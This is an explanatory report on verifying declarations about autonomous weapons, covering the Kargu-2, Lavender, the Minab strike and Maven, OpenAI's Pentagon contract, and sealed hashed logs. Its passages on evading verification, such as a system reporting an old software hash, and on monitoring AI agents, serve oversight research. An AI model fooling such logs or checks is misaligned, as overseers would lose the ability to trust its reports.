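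Declarations about biological research are the closest comparison, and their record is not encouraging. A laboratory can use the same equipment to develop a vaccine or a weapon, so an outsider has to know what people are doing with it. The Soviet Union was able to exploit this for years to hide a weapons programme. A navy with a lawful autonomous harbour gun has less to hide, because it need not conceal that the gun exists, but it could still be tempted to exaggerate how closely operators watch it.

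In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shoker, Reddie and colleagues make a more hopeful argument about the large AI models behind systems such as chatbots. They describe AI as a general-purpose technology rather than an inherently military one. States dislike revealing what their systems can do, but research on making a model safe is partly separate from research on improving its performance, so developers can share safety work while withholding performance work. Shoker and colleagues also expect voluntary measures to start small and grow into formal rules, although they concede that states can easily discard such measures.

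The separation is less clear in a weapon, because the time the harbour gun allows its operator matters to both fishermen and attackers. Shoker and colleagues' argument works better for operator training, accident investigations and the choice of who authorises an activation, all of which a state can report on without describing the software.

Launch notices suggest another way round the problem, because they concern events. If the navy warns neighbours before switching on the gun and reports every firing, the reports stay useful after a software update. The warnings tell neighbours when the gun is active without revealing how it selects a boat. The record might even reveal that something was wrong, for example if the gun began firing twice as often after an update while boat traffic stayed the same.

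Advance notice works for a fixed gun in peacetime and for tests of new weapons. It would not work for a drone on its way to attack, since no commander will announce a strike a day ahead. The missile code has the same limit. When its subscribers met in May 2026, they expressed deep concern about the use of ballistic missiles in several conflicts, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026). Notices of tests had not restrained those attacks. A state could at most report its use of weapons in combat afterwards.

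Governments may soon have more advice on adapting these models. The UN Secretary-General's advisory board on disarmament has surveyed transparency measures for established and emerging technologies, and its interim report is on the website of UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. The board plans to publish its full recommendations in June 2027, while the Geneva group is still drafting its text on autonomous weapons.

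## What has come out through channels other than official declarations?

Much of what the public knows about autonomy in recent wars has come from UN investigators, anonymous officials and company websites. Of the best-known cases, only the Libyan one involves a drone that may have worked as an autonomous weapon. The Israeli and American cases involve software that helps people choose targets. A missile that flies to coordinates an officer has entered works the same way whether they came from an AI system or a paper map. News reports can blur the difference between such software and autonomous weapons, as Reuters (2026) did in describing concern about "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Gaza, Iran and elsewhere.

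### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors sanctions on the country, reported on fighting in 2020 between the government in Tripoli and forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the key passage, in which the panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The panel added that these systems could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

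Some newspapers took this as possibly the first autonomous drone attack on people, though the panel had not claimed that. The Verge, in an article that the ICRC reprints, pointed out that the panel never explicitly said autonomous drones had killed anyone. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) likewise describes only a "possible use" of such weapons.

The panel's wording leaves open whether any drone selected its own target. The panel wrote "or", so ordinary armed drones under human control might have carried out all the attacks it described. The Kargu-2 can also run either autonomously or manually, according to the American public broadcaster KPBS (2021). Even if it flew without a data link, an operator might have picked the target before launch, which would make it a semi-autonomous weapon. "Find" suggests that the drone searched for targets itself, but the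 panel was describing how crews had programmed the drones and did not reconstruct any single attack.

The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* cites a claim by the manufacturer, STM, that the Kargu uses machine learning to select and engage targets, and that 20 of the drones can work together. After the panel's report came out, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Neither statement is strong evidence, because a company has reason to emphasise autonomy when it is looking for buyers and to play it down during a scandal.

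There was no official declaration to compare with this. Neither the Libyan government nor Turkey, which supported its forces, appears to have answered the panel in public, so outsiders still do not know which mode the crews used, whether an operator confirmed each target, or whether an autonomous attack killed anyone. A published rule that crews must confirm every target on a screen would have given the panel a specific claim to investigate, though it would not have shown what happened in 2020.

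### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to identify people in Gaza as assassination targets (summarised in Fortune, 2024). Six intelligence officers had spoken to +972 anonymously. One said they had treated the software's output as if "it were a human decision", according to SiliconANGLE's *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza* (2024). The Guardian put the number of alleged Hamas targets at 37,000. Journalists had earlier described another tool, Gospel, which reportedly recommends buildings to attack.

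The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published the answer they had sent to The Guardian. They denied using AI that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". They wrote that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. IDF directives required analysts to check each target independently, and procedures called for a separate assessment of the civilian harm expected from each strike. Four days after the first reports, an army spokesman again defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information (UPI, 2024).

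The two accounts conflict over whether Lavender identified suspects. They conflict less over the checks, because the IDF described what its directives required and the officers described what they remembered doing, so both could be accurate. The harbour navy, for example, might also have software that lists suspicious boats for its patrols to attack, and a rule that an officer must check every entry. It could truthfully publish that rule even if tired officers approved each entry after a glance.

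To judge the checks, a reader would need to know how long analysts spent on each name and how often they rejected one. The IDF could publish a rejection rate without naming a suspect or a source. A high rate would show that analysts did not simply accept the list, and that the list contained many mistakes. A rate near zero would be harder to interpret, since it could mean either an accurate database or careless analysts.

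Nobody outside the army has been able to establish whether the reports are accurate. The White House spokesman John Kirby said shortly after they appeared that the United States had not verified them, according to a Reuters story in Dawn. An analyst at RUSI, a British defence think tank, had first argued that Gospel played a limited part in targeting, but found that the later reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, he concluded that the army seemed to be using AI more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledged that outsiders could not fully test the claims without access to the army's systems.

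Neither Lavender nor Gospel is an autonomous weapon, because people decide whether to attack and other equipment delivers the bomb. Israel could therefore publish a complete and honest declaration on its autonomous weapons without mentioning either.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. American officers had created the coordinates, so an autonomous weapon did not choose the school. The dispute over AI is about how the school got onto the target list.

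President Trump said on 7 March that Iran had carried out the strike. Two days later he said he did not know enough about it and would accept the results of the military's inquiry. Defense Secretary Hegseth said only that the department was investigating. By June the United States had gone as far as saying that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths.

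Officials were more forthcoming about the software. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and lets staff plan strikes in a single program. The head of US Central Command, which ran the war, said AI could do hours or days of work in seconds. Defense One (2026) noted that Pentagon policy still required humans to select all targets. That describes planned air strikes such as the one on Minab, but Directive 3000.09 lets some weapons select their own targets.

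The first detailed account of the mistake came from people familiar with the inquiry, who told The New York Times (2026) in March that the preliminary findings blamed the United States. The school building had once belonged to the base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target. Satellite pictures showed that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that the site also gained public entrances and a sports field. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had checked the old data. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the building was on an approved target list.

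Accounts of AI's role in the Iran school strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame but thought a common human error more likely. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's systems did not share data.

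In October, Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for the software. According to EconoTimes, they said that Maven had recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct an old record, and Maven may then have passed the mistake on quickly and made it look more reliable than it was. Defense One went further and argued that the strike "indicates" that Maven lets targeting move faster than humans can check it. That may well be true, but the error alone does not prove it, because similar errors have happened without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to propose a target in Belgrade, the military assumed the agency had verified it, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese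 embassy, killing three people.

There is even less evidence about Claude, a language model that the military used with Maven and that the American company Anthropic makes. The New York Times reported that Claude helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No public evidence appears to show that the school was one of them. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

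The Pentagon could resolve much of this by publishing its findings. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported that in May an American commander called the inquiry "complex" but said it was nearing its end. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited sources who said the inquiry had sat with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence. By then, AP (2026) had pieced together its own account of the strike. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) on 8 October, members of Congress complained that the Pentagon had still neither accepted responsibility nor released the findings.

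A week later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) quoted an analyst who thought the administration did not want to remind voters of the deaths. The elections took place in early November, but no findings appear to have been published since. The American order on classification forbids officials to keep something secret because it is embarrassing, but it sets no deadline for publishing a report.

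Even an official statement that a human made the final decision would leave the main question open. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, but this was his own assessment. The published accounts don't contradict him. But witnesses had told Congress a month earlier that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions involving AI, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The person who approved the strike may have seen only a label reading "military target".

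The Pentagon could say whether software recommended the site, how many people reviewed it and how old the newest picture they saw was. It could also say whether specialists in preventing civilian harm had seen the target. Bloomberg's sources said they had not. According to the members of Congress, Central Command's staff for this work had reportedly shrunk from more than ten people to one. An enemy would gain little from these answers, though it might learn how long American target data can go without an update.

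### What did the AI companies publish?

The day before the Minab strike, OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon for classified work. The Pentagon had been negotiating with Anthropic, which wanted to bar its models from being used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic published a post explaining why it did not expect the contracts it had seen to uphold those limits. The newsletter AI News reported that the Pentagon ended the talks. Briefly's *OpenAI shares its contract language and 'red lines'* reported that the government then blacklisted Anthropic and declared it a "supply chain risk".

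The dispute made an unusual amount of information public, because each company wanted to show that its limits were sound. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said that it had asked the government to offer other AI companies the same terms and that it opposed the "supply chain risk" label. It also quoted part of its contract, which gives the Pentagon the right to use the system for "all lawful purposes". But OpenAI chose which clauses to quote, and readers cannot check them against the rest of the contract.

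OpenAI's stated limit is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", but its contract with the Pentagon is narrower. The contract forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Congressional Research Service has pointed out that the Pentagon's rule on human judgement, Directive 3000.09, does not require a human in the loop, although AI News reported that it "requires human control over autonomous weapons systems". The clause therefore does not restrict the system's use with a particular weapon unless the directive or another rule requires human control of that weapon.

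Suppose the harbour gun's navy followed American policy and bought recognition software under the same clause. The policy would let the gun fire without anyone approving each shot, so the clause would let the software direct it. A citizen who had read only the supplier's stated limit would expect this use to be prohibited.

The contract also requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, citing the version of the directive dated 25 January 2023. OpenAI says the Pentagon must therefore keep to today's standards even if it later changes its policies. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that this appears wrong, citing Supreme Court precedent and a standard treatise on contract law. Another reason for doubt is that the date appears in the sentence about testing, while the limit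 on directing weapons refers to policy without giving a date. This difference became more important in June, when the White House ordered a new version of the directive. OpenAI added wording on surveillance on 2 March but announced no change to the weapons clause.

Besides the contract, OpenAI relies on running its models only in the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. This is a strong practical barrier for a drone that has to work despite jamming, but a weaker one for a gun at a port, which could connect to a distant data centre by cable. OpenAI also keeps control of its safety software, including classifiers meant to detect forbidden uses, and has staff with security clearances "in the loop". The company describes them as engineers who help the government and researchers who help improve the systems, so "in the loop" does not mean that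 they approve attacks.

The public can therefore learn from the published terms which broad uses OpenAI intends to prevent and how it hopes to detect them, but not who in the Pentagon decides whether policy "requires human control" in a given case, what the classifiers look for, or whether OpenAI's staff can see individual military tasks. If staff discovered a breach, OpenAI could end the contract, but secrecy rules might stop it from explaining why. A yearly count of requests blocked by the safety software would reveal little about any operation, though readers would also need to know roughly what kinds of request it blocked to interpret the number.

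The weapons clause also allows most targeting advice, because software that recommends a building to an officer as a target does not "independently direct" a weapon. The published terms would therefore allow a use like the one Bloomberg's sources described in Minab, as long as a human made any decision that required human approval. Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have ruled out that use either.

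### What can outsiders learn from footage and brochures?

Researchers and campaigners also collect public information about individual weapons. For example, Automated Decision Research, part of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, keeps a public database of weapons with autonomous functions.

| Material | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sales brochure | Functions the maker offers | Whether the buyer received or used them |
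| Operator's manual | Available modes, and what the operator must do in each | Which mode a unit chose |
| Footage of an attack | Place, time, type of weapon and what it hit | Who or what selected the target |
| Wreckage | Model and often the maker | Software version and settings |

A catalogue can be useful even if it is based mostly on brochures. If a government denies having autonomous weapons, but a local company advertises one and photographs show the government's troops carrying it, a journalist has good reason to ask how the troops use it. But the entry for the Kargu-2 would have to include both STM's claim that the drone "selects and engages targets" and the company's denial, because the claim alone is advertising and not a finding.

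Open sources can show the effects of an attack in great detail. To name the dead in Minab, Airwars went through dozens of sources and rebuilt family trees, grouping siblings and linking children to parents who also died. After a local prosecutor published a list of 156 victims in April, Airwars looked for independent evidence of each one and at first found it for 152. It now has the names of at least 157 people. In the same war, the Pentagon denied hitting a sports hall in Lamerd, where 21 people died, but weapons experts found damage consistent with an American missile.

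None of this evidence shows how the targets were chosen. A video verified by The New York Times shows a Tomahawk hitting the base beside the school, but it would look the same if an analyst had found the target without software. The public learned about the old data and Maven's recommendation from people with access to the inquiry.

Footage from a drone's own camera doesn't show whether an operator approved the target. It sometimes shows a box closing around a vehicle, but software can draw that box whether or not an operator has clicked on the vehicle. The operator might give approval by pressing a key in a control room, giving a spoken order or choosing a setting before launch, and the camera would record none of these. Commanders can also cut a video before they release it, and they have little reason to publish their failures.

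A manual helps somewhat more. One for the harbour gun might show that the operator's console has a stop button but no button to approve a shot, which would be good evidence that the gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But neither the manual nor a video taken from the quay would show whether anyone was at the console on the night the gun sank a fishing boat. To find out, an investigator would need the gun's records, of the kind the Senate's draft would require, or a witness from the control room.

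## How can a declaration be checked while the details stay classified?

The harbour gun's records would show whether an operator was at the console on a given night, but also how fast the gun reacts and what its sensors can detect. A navy that cannot publish them can still make its declaration believable by letting people with clearance read them and report a conclusion, or by producing evidence that reveals only the fact in question.

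### Who is cleared to look?

The first four bodies in this table are American and the last is Dutch.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee | Voters elect the members, and their parties assign them to committees | Classified annexes, briefings and whatever else the Pentagon supplies | Unclassified reports, but not the contents of an annex |
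| Pentagon inspector general | The president, with the Senate's consent | Nearly all Pentagon records, unless the secretary blocks an inquiry on security grounds | Unclassified reports and summaries |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress | The president appoints its head, with the Senate's consent | Documents and officials relevant to an audit | Unclassified reports |
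| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | The president, with the Senate's consent | Test plans and results | A yearly report, with an unclassified version for Congress |
| Standing review commission | The defence ministry | The ministry's file on a new weapon | Legal opinions, redacted where necessary |

Committees control the money, but even when their members have clearances, they depend on the Pentagon to send them documents. In a letter of 12 August 2026, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of both armed services committees complained about cuts to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. Congress had required an analysis of the cuts' effects, but the Pentagon had not provided it by May.

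An inspector general works inside the department and can search for records. The armed forces also have their own inspectors general, who are serving officers. The Air Force inspector general reviewed the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. He found errors and confirmation bias but no violation of law. The Pentagon announced his conclusions but kept the report classified, so the public learned that the strike was a mistake but could not judge whether the mistake was reasonable.

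Auditors mostly check whether other overseers can do their work. For GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the auditors examined staffing data, interviewed officials and let the Pentagon comment on a draft. They found that the testing office's remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. But GAO can only recommend changes. According to the members' letter, the Pentagon had not acted on any of the 13 recommendations in an earlier GAO report on weapons testing.

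The testing office comes closest to checking the facts in a declaration. Congress created it in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. It reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, and is separate from the services that want the weapons.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He called some of its work "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

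GAO counted 89 authorised civilian posts in the office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. (The members' letter gives the starting figure as 126.) The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. The Army's new rifle was among those dropped, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the government watchdog POGO. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, which is used to develop and field weapons quickly. A new autonomous weapon could easily take that route.

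The reorganisation also made it harder for the remaining staff to get information they were entitled to see. They lost access to the central store of test data for about two months, and the Pentagon restricted their use of the secure rooms where people may read highly classified files. Even testers with a clearance cannot check a secret weapon if they have nowhere to read its files. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the office needs more secure space.

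Congress responded by requiring the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but the next budget request still contained the two-thirds cut that the Arms Control Association reported.

The public has also lost online access to the office's unclassified reports. By 31 July 2026, the Pentagon had taken all of them down from the web. If the office's yearly report is classified, the law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version at the same time. In the compromise defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the section on these reports also covers the office's deputy directors, whose senior posts the reorganisation had eliminated.

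A standing review commission examines whether a weapon is lawful, a narrower question than whether it works. The Dutch commission shows its reasoning, but it is part of the ministry whose weapons it reviews. A weapon can also go unreviewed for years, as Britain's Charm-3 tank round did.

### A record of what went wrong

These bodies mostly see a weapon before it enters service or after a scandal. The incident repository in the Senate committee's draft would cover part of the period in between by recording failures and near misses. Schiff's HALO Act, a separate U.S. Senate bill, would create a similar repository and make the director of the testing office responsible for it.

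A repository can show patterns that nobody at one site would notice. If an operator stops the harbour gun from firing on a rowing boat, the commander may put it down to bad luck, but if the same thing happens at five ports, the software has a fault. A cleared official could also compare the repository with the navy's public statements. If the navy had declared three stops in a year and the repository listed eleven, the navy would have to explain the difference.

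But the units that operate the weapons would have to report the incidents, and an operator who fears blame for a near miss may keep quiet. A weapon with no entries could therefore be safe, or its operators could be afraid to report. The director would also run the repository with about half the civilian posts the office had in May 2025. Neither proposal appears to require anyone to publish even yearly totals.

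The "test and evaluation repository" in the House's compromise bill seems to address a different problem, GAO's concern that the Pentagon relies on a contractor to store its test data.

### Turning a claim into something an inspector can check

An inspector would not know where to start checking the claim "an operator watches the gun throughout", even though it sounds precise. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) addresses the same problem in business software, where a firm may claim that "a person approves every external email". Before anyone looks at the evidence, the firm should specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

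For the harbour gun, the navy might specify:

- the policy: standing order 3, which requires a trained operator to be signed in at the console whenever the gun is active
- the scope: all activations in 2027
- the records: the console's log, the control room's door log, which port security keeps, and the commander's activation orders
- the rule: one activation without an operator contradicts the claim, and only complete records for every activation can support it

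Under Zhao's rules, a claim can also be undecidable. If port security lost the door log for June and the other months contained no violations, the inspector would have to report that she could not decide. Reporting "no violations found" would be less honest, because a reader might take it as approval.

A cleared inspector could then report that the port commander activated the gun 212 times and that an operator was signed in for 211 of them. The public would learn that the navy's claim was false, and roughly how far off it was, without learning anything about the sensors.

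### Evidence that reveals one fact

The public still has to trust the inspector. Arms control researchers have looked for evidence that a distrustful outsider could check without learning secrets. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a way to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead without recording its design. In simplified terms, the owner preloads radiation detectors with the negative of a genuine warhead's image. Neutrons then pass through the tested object and add its image to the detectors. If the two objects match, the detectors end up uniformly filled and show no picture.

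*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. Software has no equally convenient check, and methods for examining the inside of an AI model are not yet conclusive enough to serve as one.

Other methods use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file or construct two files with the same hash. A state can therefore publish the hash of a secret document today and prove years later that it has not changed the document.

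*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) applies this to disarmament. A state commits itself at the outset to a complete list of its sensitive sites and weapons, then reveals the entries in stages as talks and inspections progress. The harbour navy could do something simpler and print the hash of its classified annex at the foot of the public declaration. If the gun later killed someone, legislators could confirm that the annex they were reading had not been altered since before the accident.

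In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), two physicists who belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed using hashes to check attacks. They had in mind a treaty that would ban most autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. Since the same drone could be either, inspectors would look for evidence that a person had ordered each attack.

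Under the proposal, a recorder at the operator's console saves the images the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open for anyone to study, stores only the record's hash and the time. A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot and stores its own time and hash.

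The console also sends its hash to the weapon. If inspectors find that hash in the weapon's box, it shows that the console and the weapon were in contact, and the command must predate the shot. A treaty organisation collects the hashes during inspections. Anyone who stole its database would learn nothing useful about the attacks.

In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) added that the organisation could ask for the full records months later, once they no longer mattered to the fighting, and could select both suspicious attacks and random ones. He expects the costs to be negligible because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks. Without a treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes as a confidence-building measure.

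### Sealing the harbour gun's log

The harbour gun needs a slightly different record, because nobody orders its individual shots. Gubrud and Altmann would allow some defensive weapons of this kind if a person supervises them and they wait for a human decision as long as safety permits. The record must therefore show who switched the gun on, who was watching, and how long the operator had to stop it.

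Suppose the gun sinks a boat early on 14 March.

1. The console logs that the port commander authorised the activation at 01:30 and that operator 17 was signed in. The gun began tracking the boat at 02:14:07 and fired at 02:14:27, and nobody pressed stop. The log includes a copy of what was on the screen.
2. A computer calculates the log's hash. The navy publishes the hash within a minute and keeps the log secret.
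3. In November, after a complaint from a fisherman's family, an inspector with clearance asks for the log. The navy shows it to her in a secure room.
4. She calculates the hash of the file in front of her and compares it with the one published in March.

| File | Hash (invented and shortened) |
|---|---|
| Log sealed on 14 March | 7c1e…a94 |
| File shown to the inspector in November | 7c1e…a94 |
| The same file with the activation time changed by one minute | e05b…31d |

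The first two hashes match, so she can announce that the log is the one the navy sealed in March and that it shows an operator on duty. Anyone can look up the published hash, but the public has to trust her account of what the log contains.

A short log needs extra protection. Suppose it contained only the operator's number, the second at which the gun fired and whether anyone pressed stop. With 200 possible operators, 86,400 seconds in a day and two outcomes, there are about 35 million possible logs. An attacker could hash all of them on a laptop and see which one matched. The navy can prevent this by adding a long random number before it calculates the hash:

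c = H(r ‖ m)

Here m is the log, r is the random number, ‖ joins them together, H is the hash function, and c is the hash the navy publishes. The inspector receives both m and r. An attacker who does not know r can no longer test guesses about m.

Publishing a hash after every shot reveals nothing new if the gun is in a port where everyone can hear it. A drone unit that published a hash after every attack would reveal how often it attacked. It could instead publish one hash a day, even on days without an attack. Its computer would hash each record, combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash remained. To check one record out of 1,024, an inspector would need that record and ten other hashes to recompute the published one, without seeing the other 1,023 records.

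### What does a matching hash prove?

A match proves that nobody altered the log after the navy published the hash. An officer could still have altered it before then, so the navy should publish the hash within a minute rather than at the end of the month.

A match does not prove that the log is true. If the console's clock was wrong, or someone had borrowed operator 17's key, the log would be wrong but the hash would still match. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is hard to prove that a command came from a particular person. Their video of the operator's hands makes faking harder but not impossible.

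A match also does not prove that the navy logged every firing. The same limit applies to records of civilian AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder for such agents but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because the recorder cannot seal an event that never reaches it. *Hearsay* (2026), which grades the records that agents leave, counts a log signed only by the system itself as independently checkable only if something the system did not write confirms it.

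Zhao likewise requires a record from another source in which every relevant action must appear. For the harbour gun, this could be an ammunition count, because firing uses up shells. An inspector could subtract the shells left from the shells delivered and compare the result with the number in the sealed logs. If 40 shells were missing and the logs accounted for 30, she would know that 10 had gone unrecorded. Drones that dive onto their targets are just as easy to count, because each is destroyed in the attack.

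The log also cannot show that the operator had time to think. It shows that 20 seconds passed between tracking and firing, but the operator may have spent 15 of them on something else. Zhao lists what an approver understood among the things that cannot be established even when every record survives. Trials are better evidence of whether operators have time to think. Under the HALO Act, testing "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation, but the bill does not require such tests.

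### What if the software changes after the inspection?

The most serious objection to checking an autonomous weapon is that engineers can change it after the inspection. Gubrud and Altmann raised this themselves in 2013, writing that turning a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one might be as simple as flipping a switch in the software. Altmann adds that armed forces would consider an inspection of their control software far too intrusive, and that even a successful one would prove little because engineers could quickly load a different version.

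Even a small change could matter a great deal at the port, for example if an update shortened the operator's 20 seconds to two.

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking what a weapon did rather than trying to prove what it might do. If the gun fires after two seconds, the sealed log will record it. They argued in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that the risk of later exposure should deter states from breaking a ban. That seems plausible in peacetime, but in a war, a government that hopes to win within weeks may not care what an inspector finds next year. It can also refuse to hand over the records, which would look suspicious but would not prove a violation.

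The navy could also use hashes to expose unannounced software updates. The gun would add the hash of the program it was running to every log, and the inspector would compare it with the hash of the version the testers had approved. But the hash cannot show whether an update matters, because it changes even when an engineer corrects a spelling mistake on the display.

Someone therefore has to decide which updates need a new review. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the duty to review a weapon should apply again when an update or retraining changes its behaviour, because the weapon in use is no longer the one that lawyers examined. The HALO Act would require new approval for a variant whose algorithms "materially differ" from those of the approved weapon, which leaves the Pentagon to decide what is material.

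Sealing the software leaves a gap, because the gun reports its own hash and a dishonest navy could program it to keep reporting the old one after the software changed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a possible check, which is to rerun a computation and see whether it happened as stated. The paper mentions autonomous weapons only as a possible subject for other agreements, but the method could apply here. An inspector could feed the sensor data from 14 March into the approved software. If the software classified the boat as crewed, although the gun had fired, the gun had probably been running something else. The inspector would need access to the secret software and data, so this method suits a cleared inspector and not a rival state.

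Most of this research is less useful for weapons because it concerns very large AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for example, sets out six layers of verification for large-scale development and deployment. Large models need data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for and count, but the harbour gun's software might run on a computer that fits under a desk.

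Special hardware might eventually prevent a forbidden change. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses secure devices that could be attached to AI chips to check or enforce rules about their use. States might use these devices to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. A device that enforces the rules could prevent the weapon from firing unless someone had signed in, whereas one that only checks would leave the owner free to stop cooperating at any moment.

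The same work calls this use "quite speculative", for good reasons. Engineers would have to turn a promise about human control into a rule that a chip can test. They would also have to stop the owner from replacing the chip when war broke out, and let foreigners confirm that it controlled the weapon without learning much else about the weapon. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also treats installing the device in a weapon, and proving that it is there, as difficult.

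Large weapons programmes are harder to hide than a single software update. Gubrud and Altmann expect that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials under autonomous control, which inspectors or foreign intelligence services could notice. Altmann suggests watching for reactions too quick for a human, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than a realistic number of operators could control. But simulation may reduce the need for visible trials, and these signs would not reveal new software in one gun at one port.

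Legislators in the port's own country can accept many of these limits because they can send an inspector back after each major update, and a late finding can still help a fisherman's family claim compensation. A rival state that relies on a promise not to build a roaming version of the gun needs to know before the first attack whether that promise has been broken, but sealed logs can provide evidence only afterwards.

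## Do public categories keep their meaning as the weapons change?

An inspector can learn from a sealed log that the harbour gun was running new software in November, but not whether the navy's public description still fits the gun. A label such as "semi-autonomous" can stay in use after an update has made it wrong. What a government has to report also depends on these labels, so a mislabelled weapon can go unreported.

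### Which weapons skip the senior review?

The yearly lists that the Pentagon owes Congress are built mainly on the senior review. Section 1.2 of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) exempts four kinds of weapon from it:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that fire on equipment to protect staffed installations, or vehicles and ships with people on board, from time-critical or massed attacks
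- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that fire on equipment to protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment

An exempt weapon does not have to appear in the lists unless there was a problem with its legal review. Congress could therefore receive an accurate report with no entries even if the military had fielded thousands of semi-autonomous drones and hundreds of defensive guns that year.

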